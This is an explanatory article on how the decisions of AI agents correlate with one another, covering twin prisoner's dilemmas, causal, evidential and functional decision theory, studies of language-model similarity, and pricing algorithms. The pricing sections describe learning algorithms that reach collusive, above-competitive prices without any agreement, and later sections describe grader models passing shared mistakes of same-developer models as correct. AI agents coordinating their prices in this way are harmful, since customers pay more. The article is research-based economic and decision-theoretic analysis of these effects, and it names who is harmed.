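# Correlation between an AI agent's actions and those of other agents or its environment

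## What does it mean for an agent's action to be correlated with something outside it?

In decision theory and game theory, an agent's action is correlated with something outside the agent when learning of the action changes the probability of that other thing. The other thing may be a second agent's action, an earlier prediction, or a hidden fact about the agent's surroundings. Correlation in this broad sense includes cause and effect, as well as cases where the action has no influence on the other thing. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which can be both a way of procrastinating and evidence that the air in the room is bad.

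Reasoning from one's own choice to somebody else's is more relevant to AI agents than to people or firms, for whom it has long been considered a philosophical curiosity, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) remark in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. Users tend to pick from the few most capable models, so two agents that meet in a market or a negotiation often run on the same model family, and sometimes they are the same system. Kundu and colleagues argue that nobody should assume the agents in such an economy decide independently.

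### Two instances of one model play a game

Suppose two companies each deploy an agent, and both agents are instances of the same language model, meaning one trained network running twice. The agents meet once, cannot communicate, and choose at the same time. Each can give up 1 point to give the other 2. Giving up the point counts as cooperating, and keeping it counts as defecting. The table lists the agent's payoff first and that of its co-player (the other agent) second.

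| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| **Agent defects** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game, which we will call the running game, is a prisoner's dilemma, a type of game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in early 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the type by the order of its payoffs, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. In the running game, these payoffs are 2, 1, 0, and −1. The "pay a cost, give a benefit" version comes from Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2016), where the benefit b is larger than the cost c.

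In the textbook analysis, if the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better by one point either way, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperation. Under the definition, which goes back to Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), one strategy dominates another when it gives the player a higher payoff whatever strategies the other players use.

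That paper also defines what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the running game, because defecting raises a player's payoff from 1 to 2 if the other cooperates and from −1 to 0 if the other defects. In this equilibrium each agent gets 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

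Both ideas assume that each participant "acts independently", as Nash stated at the outset. His test for an equilibrium changes one strategy at a time. Capraro and Halpern identify where the assumption enters the standard definition of a best response. A player compares two strategies using the same probabilities for what the others will do, so the player's beliefs about the others do not change when the player considers switching. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call such players opaque to one another.

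In the table, the assumption amounts to comparing cells within a column. If the two instances are so alike that they always make the same choice, the cells in which only one agent cooperates never occur, so each of these comparisons is between an outcome that can happen and one that cannot. This is a plausible but disputed reason to stop comparing within columns.

Nobody defends dominance reasoning in every setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. His reasoning fails because studying raises the probability of passing. Everybody agrees that a decision should take into account how an action changes the probabilities by *causing* something. It is harder to say whether it should do the same when the action changes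 them only by being evidence.

### Seeing an action and setting it

Two different probabilities answer to the phrase "the chance that the co-player cooperates if the agent does".

The *conditional* probability, P(co-player cooperates | agent cooperates), is the probability that the co-player cooperates once we learn that the agent cooperated. The *interventional* probability, P(co-player cooperates | do(agent cooperates)), is the probability that the co-player would cooperate if an outside intervention made the agent cooperate, overriding whatever normally determines its action. The "do" notation comes from the causal calculus of computer scientist Judea Pearl.

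A common cause pulls the two apart. Take this example:

- Training has made the model either friendly or hostile, with probability 1/2 each, and nobody knows which.
- Each instance of a friendly model cooperates with probability 0.9 and each instance of a hostile one with probability 0.1, and the instances draw their random numbers separately.

Suppose an observer sees the first instance cooperate. The probability that the model is friendly rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability that the second instance cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the first instance had defected, the second would cooperate with probability 0.18. Now suppose an engineer overwrites the first instance's output with "cooperate". The overwritten output is not evidence about the training, so the model is still friendly with probability 0.5, and the second instance cooperates with probability 0.5 × 0.9 +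 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. This probability is the same if the engineer overwrites the output with "defect".

Everitt and colleagues write the difference in general form. Let a be the action, e the outcome and s a hidden state that may influence both:

P(e | a) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Conditioning on the action changes the probability of the hidden state, whereas intervening cuts the link from the hidden state to the action and so leaves that probability unchanged. For example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, when a coin's bias is unknown, a toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too, though it has no influence on the next one. If someone instead places the coin heads up on the table, that gives no evidence about how the next toss will land.

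### Where the dependence comes from

The most familiar source of correlation is causal influence, where one agent's action changes what another agent perceives and the other responds. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index very quickly fell by about 9% and high-frequency traders, who trade through programs, played a major role. When one program sells, it pushes the price down, and other programs that track the price react. In such cases the two probabilities move together, because forcing one program to sell would also have set off the others.

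In the running game, the agents choose simultaneously and without contact, so neither can causally influence the other unless information about its choice leaks. Capraro and Halpern study such leaks using a "translucent" player, which intends to cooperate but thinks that, if it switched to defection, the co-player would notice with probability α and defect in return. If the co-player doesn't detect a switch, it cooperates with probability β. Cooperation is the better choice exactly when αβb is greater than c, which in the running game means that αβ exceeds 1/2. An AI agent whose co-player could read its reasoning before choosing would be translucent in this sense.

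Shared training can be a common cause of two agents' actions. Conitzer and Oesterheld ask what an AI system should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent trained with the same learning algorithm on the same or similar data. The friendly-or-hostile model above is a toy version of that case. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, add that agents can also be similar without a shared origin, when they face similar tasks and independently arrive at similar solutions. In either case, setting one agent's action from outside would not change the other's.

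Software can also run the same computation twice. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that different people may send out copies of one software agent to act for them, and that these copies may meet. Strictly, a copy is a co-player that runs the same model on the same input. If the computation involves no randomness, the two outputs must be the same. A prisoner's dilemma played once against a copy is called a twin prisoner's dilemma.

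This resembles an extreme case of common cause, except that knowing everything about the cause doesn't tell the agent what it will decide. An agent could have a full record of its weights and input, and know every relevant fact about its training, but still not know what its computation will return until it has run. Once it has the answer, it also knows its copy's answer. Everitt and colleagues call decisions that come from the same source code logically connected. An ordinary intervention ignores this connection too. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that even when a causal diagram shows both actions depending on one decision function, intervening on one action cuts every arrow leading into it, including the one from the shared function.

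Two agents that run the same language model aren't necessarily exact copies. Kundu and colleagues note that they also need the same numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Small differences can matter. In the experiments in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), one language model played both sides of a game that rewarded settling on the same convention, and coordination got worse when each instance had a different role.

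Randomness also weakens the link, because language models usually pick their words partly by chance. Suppose a model is known to cooperate 70% of the time and each instance samples independently. Then the co-player cooperates with probability 0.7 whatever the agent does, so the agent's own choice is no evidence about the co-player's. Lewis (1979) allowed for this in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, noting that two people may be poor guides to each other because both are apt to choose at random. The correlation returns if the agent is unsure of the 70% rate, because its own choice is then evidence about the rate, and so about the co-player's choice.

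Agents do not always benefit from matching each other's choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested independent copies of one model in one-shot games without communication, where each copy knew that its counterpart was the same model. In two-player games, the copies scored above the Nash baseline in most types of game. But copies of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) scored below it in games where the players do well only by choosing differently, which copies that always choose alike cannot do. They also scored below it in "battle of the sexes", where the players want to match but disagree about which match is best.

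The last source of correlation is one agent's prediction of another. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple example, a small program called ϵGroundedFairBot that can read its opponent's code. With 1% probability it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move. It therefore always cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and cooperates 1% of the time with one that always defects. The opponent's code determines the bot's move, and the opponent's actual move comes too late to affect it. An engineer could therefore change the bot's behaviour by rewriting the opponent's code, but not by overwriting the opponent's final output.

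Prediction and repeated computation overlap, because one way to predict an agent is to simulate it, which runs its computation a second time. Lewis called simulation the predictive process *par excellence* and added that a replica's choice can serve as a prediction of the original's even if the replica chooses later.

Simulation can also give an agent a causal reason to cooperate, one that two agents who were merely alike would not have. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players jointly simulate their game before playing it, and each agent has to consider that it may be inside the simulation. If it is, its choice affects what the other agent does in the real game.

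### How much correlation makes cooperation pay

Write q_C for the probability that the co-player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q_D for the probability that the co-player cooperates given that the agent defects. Both are conditional probabilities. From the payoff table, the agent's expected payoff given that it cooperates is

q_C × 1 + (1 − q_C) × (−1) = 2q_C − 1,

and its expected payoff given that it defects is

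q_D × 2 + (1 − q_D) × 0 = 2q_D.

Cooperation has the higher conditional payoff when 2q_C − 1 is greater than 2q_D, that is, exactly when

**q_C − q_D > 1/2.**

The difference q_C − q_D measures how much more likely the co-player is to cooperate when the agent cooperates than when it defects. If the difference is zero, the agent's action is no evidence about the co-player's, and if it is one, the co-player's action can be predicted with certainty from the agent's. The table shows examples for three values.

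| q_C − q_D | Example values | Payoff given cooperation | Payoff given defection | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q_C = 0.50, q_D = 0.50 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | q_C = 0.75, q_D = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | q_C = 0.95, q_D = 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 |

Other pairs with the same difference change the two payoffs but not the last column. With no correlation, we get the textbook result: defection is ahead by exactly the one point an agent gives up by cooperating.

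The threshold of 1/2 is specific to these payoffs. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, the condition becomes q_C − q_D > c/b. For the translucent player, q_C = β and q_D = (1 − α)β, so the difference is αβ. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/3. In Lewis's version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and leaving it gives the partner a million, so a difference of just over 0.001 is enough. Such a small threshold weakens the idea that only near-perfect copies raise the problem.

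The same inequality appears in evolutionary biology as Hamilton's rule, under which cooperation spreads when rb > c. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* uses a form of the rule in which r is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does, which equals q_C − q_D. The rule concerns what selection favours, so it doesn't settle what a reasoning agent ought to choose.

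The difference between q_C and q_D is enough only because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount whatever the co-player does. If the payoffs are instead 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains two points against a cooperator but only one against a defector. The condition for cooperating becomes 3q_C > 1 + 4q_D, so the agent needs to know both probabilities.

The difference between q_C and q_D is a separate quantity from the rate at which two agents agree, though the two are easy to confuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an opponent guaranteed to take the same action as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite action 10% of the time. If that holds whichever action the agent takes, q_C is 0.9 and q_D is 0.1, so the difference is 0.8, well above 1/2. The conditional payoffs are 0.8 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting. Lewis stated his threshold in terms of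 agreement, using the average of the probabilities of a match given each action. For the running game, his formula requires an average above 75%.

Two agents can often act alike without their actions being correlated. For example, two unrelated agents that each defect 95% of the time match in about 90% of games, because both nearly always defect. Yet each cooperates with probability 0.05 whatever the other does, so their actions are uncorrelated. An agent therefore cannot tell from frequent agreement alone whether its own choice is evidence about the other's.

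Decision theorists dispute whether an agent should use conditional probabilities when it chooses. Lewis, who worked out his version of the threshold, did not think that anyone should act on it. In the friendly-or-hostile example, conditional probabilities give expected payoffs of 0.64 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting. The interventional probability of 0.5 gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting would still lead by one point at any other interventional probability, because the co-player would be equally likely to cooperate whichever action the agent took. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by its causal effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT) by the payoff expected conditional on taking it. Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent choose as if it set the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

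Lewis would defect no matter how alike the two players were or how sure they were of deciding alike, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* holds instead that an agent would do better to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to act identically. This disagreement makes no practical difference in the running game when the correlation is below the threshold, because the conditional payoffs then favour defection too.

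## How alike are the decisions of AI systems, and where does the likeness come from?

In the running example, the conditional payoffs favour cooperating only when one agent's cooperation makes the other's more likely by over 50 percentage points. Most of the evidence on whether real AI systems are that strongly correlated is indirect. Studies of similarity usually count how often two models produce the same output. This rate is easier to measure than correlation, and it can be high even when the outputs are uncorrelated.

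### Shared mistakes and shared metaphors

Two models may agree on a correct answer simply because both know it, so such agreement reveals little about how alike they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at questions that both models got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the data covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models were wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the average over 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

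Random choice is a weak baseline because many exam questions have one wrong answer that tempts nearly everybody, so any two competent test-takers would share some errors. The differences between pairs of models are more informative, because every pair faced the same questions. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers and architectures. This may be partly because the questions that two strong models both miss are likely to be the trickiest, or to have a faulty answer key.

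In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests that have no right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored the similarity between answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

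These scores are less striking when compared with a better baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed part of the same data and found that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all same-request pairs exceed 0.8 under one sampling method, so the answers are still more alike than this baseline, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Nobody yet knows whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. In their sample of 15 newer models, 80% of the metaphors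 compared time to a river, which is also one of the oldest human metaphors for it.

### Same exam answers, different conduct

Models can differ widely in how often they cooperate in games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, making 826,990 decisions in total. All the models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on games that reward coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

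Models that make the same mistakes in exams behave very differently in a prisoner's dilemma because the game has no answer key. Every developer trains towards the correct answers to exam questions, and the models learn from much the same text, so they tend to share both knowledge and gaps. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model can understand the payoffs perfectly and still cooperate or defect, depending on what its training taught it to value and how it reads the situation. Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did, and concluded that capability benchmarks do not reveal how likely a model is to cooperate.

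Models from the same company don't necessarily act alike. Over successive releases, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Models can also differ in when they cooperate, which an average doesn't show. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

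These rates describe models one at a time, so they do not give q_C − q_D directly, but they allow a rough calculation. Suppose an agent meets another instance of its own model but does not know which model it runs on. It thinks the most and the least cooperative models in Affonso's study are equally likely, and the two instances sample independently. Then the co-player cooperates with probability 0.70 if the agent cooperates and 0.17 if it defects, a difference of 0.53, which is just over the threshold. With rates of 60% and 10% in place of the two extremes, the difference drops to 0.27. So even this record spread barely produces enough correlation, and only for an agent that is very unsure of its own model's cooperation rate.

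In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) studied all 276 possible pairs of 23 open-weight models, including each model paired with itself. To measure how alike two models are internally, they fed both the same texts and recorded the activations, the numbers each layer produces while processing a text. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how similarly the two models arrange the texts relative to one another, averaging over all pairs of layers. The least similar pair, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, scored 0.106.

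The pairs played four games that call for cooperation in a broad sense. One was a five-round public goods game, in which players pay into a pot that grows by 30% and is then split equally. Each contributed dollar costs its giver 35 cents and gives the other player 65, which makes each round a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of about 0.54. An increase in similarity from 0 to 1 was associated with 35% more money in this game, 88% more correct answers in a word-guessing game, 30% more money when dividing a dollar, and 4.5% higher scores in a number-guessing game. In the public goods and dollar games, the association remained after controlling for how close the two models' numerical choices were. Across the cooperation games, internal similarity also predicted outcomes better than whether the models were identical, came from the same family, split text into tokens the same way or were close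 in size. In four creative tasks, however, similar pairs produced fewer distinct ideas.

This is good evidence that similar models do well together, but weaker evidence that their choices are correlated when they cannot react to each other. Except in the word game, each player saw the other's choice and reasoning after every round. Similar models may be better at interpreting each other's choices and reasoning and responding to them, which is ordinary causal influence.

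### When the aim is to differ

Similar decisions are a problem when agents need to do different things. Suppose two delivery agents must each choose road A or road B. If they choose the same road, a jam keeps both from finishing the trip and each scores 0. If they choose different roads, each scores 1. Two agents running the same deterministic model on the same input will choose the same road every time. Better reasoning doesn't help, because if one agent works out that the other will take A and switches to B, the other switches as well.

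If each agent flips its own fair coin, they take different roads half the time. More generally, if two copies each independently take road A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2 and only 0.18 at p = 0.9. With n roads, two agents that each choose uniformly at random avoid a collision with probability (n − 1)/n. Two dissimilar models can do better if one always takes A and the other always takes B. Copies can do this too if their inputs differ in a way they can use, such as a unit number.

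*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on games of this sort. "Algorithmic monoculture" means many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. The paper distinguishes primary monoculture, the similarity agents show when they have no incentive to match or differ, from strategic monoculture, in which agents raise or lower their similarity in response to incentives. In the experiment, 16 language models answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, 50 times each under three sets of instructions. One set asked only for a valid answer, one promised a reward for giving the same answer as another language model, and one promised a reward for giving a different answer. The researchers gave the same tasks to 301 people, each paired with another person. The table shows how often two players gave the same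 answer.

| Pair | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column of figures shows primary monoculture, and changes from that column show strategic monoculture. When asked for any positive number, models gave "1" in 6% of answers, but this rose to 79% when the goal was to match answers. Models are far better than people at finding a common answer, but far worse at avoiding one.

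In their written reasoning, the models usually recognized that they should pick something obscure, but instances of the same model kept picking the same obscure things. The models could produce other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two instances agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, also reduced agreement, but it did this in all three conditions, which made matching harder. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed the rates by only about two points.

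The agreement in the table comes from independent draws, so it involves no correlation for someone who already knows the answers each model tends to give. This matters a great deal in the running game but hardly at all in matching and differing games, where the payoff depends only on how often the players choose the same answer.

### Pricing algorithms that experiment in step

Agents that initially share only a learning rule can become correlated as they learn. Several years before the language-model studies above, economists worked out two ways this happens to pricing software.

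Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers whose algorithms test different prices and track the resulting profit, but ignore the rival's price. Each uses a method called UCB, for upper confidence bound. For every price it computes

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current period and n is the number of times it has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest total. The second term is a bonus that grows for prices it has neglected, so it keeps testing them.

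The running game serves as a small example if cooperating means charging a high price, defecting means undercutting, and profits contain no random noise.

1. In the first two periods, each algorithm tries both prices once in random order. Take the start that looks worse for high prices, where the sellers try them in opposite orders. Each then has one record of charging high against an undercutting rival (−1) and one of undercutting a high-priced rival (+2).
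2. The two algorithms now hold identical records, and the formula involves no chance, so they choose alike in period 3. Their records stay identical, and they choose alike in every later period too.
3. Both undercut, on the strength of that early +2. But they now undercut together and earn 0, so the average for undercutting sinks from 2 to 1, then to 2/3, and by the seventh trial to 2/7.
4. The bonus for the high price grows meanwhile. In period 9 the high price comes out ahead, and both sellers switch to it at once and earn 1.
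5. After that, the average for the high price climbs towards 1. Each algorithm still tests undercutting now and then, but always in the same period as the other, so the test earns 0. Neither sees the +2 again.

Hansen and colleagues proved that this happens for any two prices that form such a dilemma. From the third period on, the sellers always choose the same price as each other, and the share of periods with low prices shrinks to zero. Each algorithm learns what each of its prices earns from data in which the rival's price matches its own, so it has almost no data on what it would earn by changing its price while the rival's stayed the same.

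When sellers can choose among many prices, the same gap leads them to misread demand, as Hansen and colleagues show in an online appendix. In their simulations, a seller's sales equal 0.48 − 0.9 × (its own price) + 0.6 × (the rival's price). If both charge 0.40, each sells 0.36. If one seller raises its price to 0.50 alone, its sales fall by 0.09, but if both do, its sales fall by only 0.03. A seller that has only seen the two prices move together, and leaves the rival's price out of its model, will therefore estimate that sales fall by 0.3 per unit of price, when the true figure for a lone move is 0.9. The best price on that estimate is 0.48 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.80, which is what a monopolist owning both firms would charge. If past prices are uncorrelated, the seller estimates the effect of its own price correctly even though it ignores the rival, and prices settle at the Nash equilibrium of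 0.40.

Which of these happens depends on how noisy profits are. Hansen and colleagues simulated two million periods with 91 possible prices. When random swings in profit far outweighed the effect of price, the median price was 0.47, and only 3% of runs ended with the two sellers within a cent of each other. When there was little noise, the median rose to 0.75 and 69% of runs ended that close. Noise gives the sellers different records, so they stop changing their prices in step. Making each seller experiment at random times had a similar effect, with prices near 0.41 at every noise level.

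There is little evidence from real markets. For 830 products on Amazon in 2014 and 2015, the prices of the top two sellers tended to be either almost uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. When demand for a product was steadier, judged by its flow of new reviews, the top two sellers' prices were more correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. That fits the theory, but Hansen and colleagues could not see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and they do not claim that their mechanism explains the pattern.

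### Learners whose estimates move together

Random timing is not always a cure. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that learners can become coupled even when each experiments at random moments of its own. They studied Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps an estimate of each action's long-run value. After every move, it shifts the estimate for the action it took towards what it just experienced and leaves the others alone. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks an action at random. In the running game, the cycle goes like this:

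1. While both learners cooperate, each one's estimate for cooperating stays close to the value of mutual cooperation.
2. Now and then one of them defects at random and earns 2. Its estimate for defecting creeps up until it overtakes the estimate for cooperating, and that learner starts to defect regularly.
3. The other learner now earns −1 whenever it cooperates. Its estimate for cooperating slips, and it soon defects as well.
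4. Both now earn 0. Since each defects in nearly every period, each updates its estimate for defecting constantly, and that estimate falls fast.
5. The estimate for cooperating hardly moves, because the learners seldom cooperate. It still largely reflects the time when both did.
6. Defecting soon looks worse than cooperating to both learners, and they return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

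Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The learners are linked because their estimates become outdated at the same time. They do not store each other's past moves, so neither can threaten or punish the other.

Coupling requires that the learners experiment rarely enough. Banchio and Mantegazza derived the limit for a continuous-time approximation in which both learners start with the same estimates. Where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, their condition comes to

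(1 − ε)² > c/b.

The left side is the largest value that q_C − q_D can reach when two learners always prefer the same action and experiment independently. So the coupled state exists only where the actions can be correlated strongly enough to pass the previous section's threshold for cooperation, although neither learner represents the other or computes a correlation. In the running game, this requires the learners to experiment less than about 29% of the time. At 10%, according to the formula, they favour cooperation 94% of the time once they are coupled, though from some starting estimates they end up defecting instead.

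Updating every action's estimate at the same speed solves this problem. One way to do this is to tell each learner what the action it didn't take would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners of this kind stop playing dominated actions, and they suggest that the operator of an online market could supply the information. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recounts a similar result from a simple pricing game, in which Q-learners reached competitive prices with full feedback but higher prices with partial feedback.

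Random experimentation kept prices low for Hansen and colleagues but did not prevent cooperation here. Hansen and colleagues' sellers averaged their whole history and chose from 91 prices, whereas the Q-learners give more weight to recent experience and choose between two actions. Because set-ups can differ in these ways, it would be rash to predict an outcome from an algorithm's name alone.

Correlated learning is one of several routes to high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines sellers that repeatedly fit a demand model that leaves out the rival, then charge the price it recommends. The paper reports that earlier studies of such sellers got high prices only by adding a link between the firms, either correlated experiments or imitation of each other's prices, while independent experiments led back to the Nash price. It finds that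 simple pricing routines can produce high prices without learned threats. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) also cites work in which sellers that ignore their rivals end up at the Nash price, and other work in which correlated experiments lead them to different prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) traces high prices to commitment, since a firm that deploys an algorithm binds itself to a way of responding.

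### Who pays

Mutual cooperation benefits the two players in the running game, but when the players are sellers, it harms their customers. In Hansen and colleagues' demand model, moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price doubles the price, cuts the quantity customers buy by a third and raises each seller's profit by a third. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) relays the argument that this harm comes from the prices, whatever learning process led to them. The paper also distinguishes high prices in general from collusion in the narrow sense, where the behaviour of several firms jointly sustains them. That distinction matters to regulators because neither mechanism above involves an agreement, a threat or any intent to collude.

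When firms screen job applicants with similar models, the same people can be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Part of that gap is legitimate, since any sensible screening will repeatedly reject unqualified applicants, but mistakes that the models share also cause repeated rejections. Similar screening can hurt employers too. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms choose whether their AI screeners read CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the screeners read different documents, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 69% if they read the same one.

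Ballestero and colleagues cite Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who warned in 2023 that traders who take their signals from the same base model may herd and make markets more fragile. The losses would then reach people who never used the model.

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used strong models instead of an answer key to grade other models' answers. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

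## Should a rational agent count the correlation when it chooses?

The pricing algorithms above become correlated without representing each other. An agent that does reason about its co-player has to decide how their similarity should affect its choice, and philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory share a starting point. Each has the agent weight the utility U(o) of every possible outcome o by a probability, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. As Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set things out, the theories differ only in the probability they use. In simplified notation, the value of an action a is:

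- **EDT:** Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)
- **CDT:** Σ_o P(o | do(a)) · U(o)
- **FDT:** Σ_o P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

F is the agent's decision procedure, x is its input, and F(x) is its output. The CDT formula changes only the action's effects when the action changes, while the FDT formula also changes everything that runs or accurately models the procedure.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs of the running game, the calculations go as follows.

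- An EDT agent expects 1 if it cooperates, because its copy will then have cooperated too, and 0 if it defects. It cooperates.
- A CDT agent gives some probability p to the copy's cooperating and holds p fixed, since it cannot influence the copy. It expects 2p − 1 from cooperating and 2p from defecting, so it defects.
- An FDT agent sees one computation with two sets of consequences. If the computation returns "cooperate", both instances cooperate and it gets 1. If it returns "defect", it gets 0. It cooperates.

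Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) formulates CDT without a "do" operator. The agent evaluates each action a by Σ_K P(K) · U(K and a), an average over hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend on its actions. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, one hypothesis is that the copy cooperates whatever the agent does, and the other is that it defects whatever the agent does. The agent uses the same probabilities for these hypotheses when evaluating each action, so it again defects.

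### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument has been about a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) described in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent has enormous confidence in a being's power to predict its choices. The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. The being has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

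| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the being is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is proportional to money. Then an EDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. A CDT agent takes both, because the opaque box is already full or empty and taking both adds $1,000 in either case. An FDT agent takes one box, because the being's model of the agent gives the same answer as the agent's own procedure 99% of the time.

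In his 1979 paper, Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, a prisoner who leaves a thousand dollars gives the partner a million. Each prisoner's million therefore depends on what the partner does, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction. Lewis argued that nobody has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. A replica's choice is such a process, and another person in the same predicament is a replica of sorts, even if a poor one. The partner's choice can therefore replace the prediction.

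The running game has the same form. Defecting amounts to taking 1 point from a transparent box, and an opaque box holds 2 points if the co-player did not take its own point. (Subtracting 1 from each total gives the payoffs in the original table.) Anyone who would take one box therefore needs a special reason not to cooperate with a copy, and anyone who would defect against a copy should take both boxes. Lewis also used the identity against people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to matter, since prisoner's dilemmas are common. He called them "the most down-to-earth versions of Newcomb's Problem now available".

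### Choosing for effects and choosing for news

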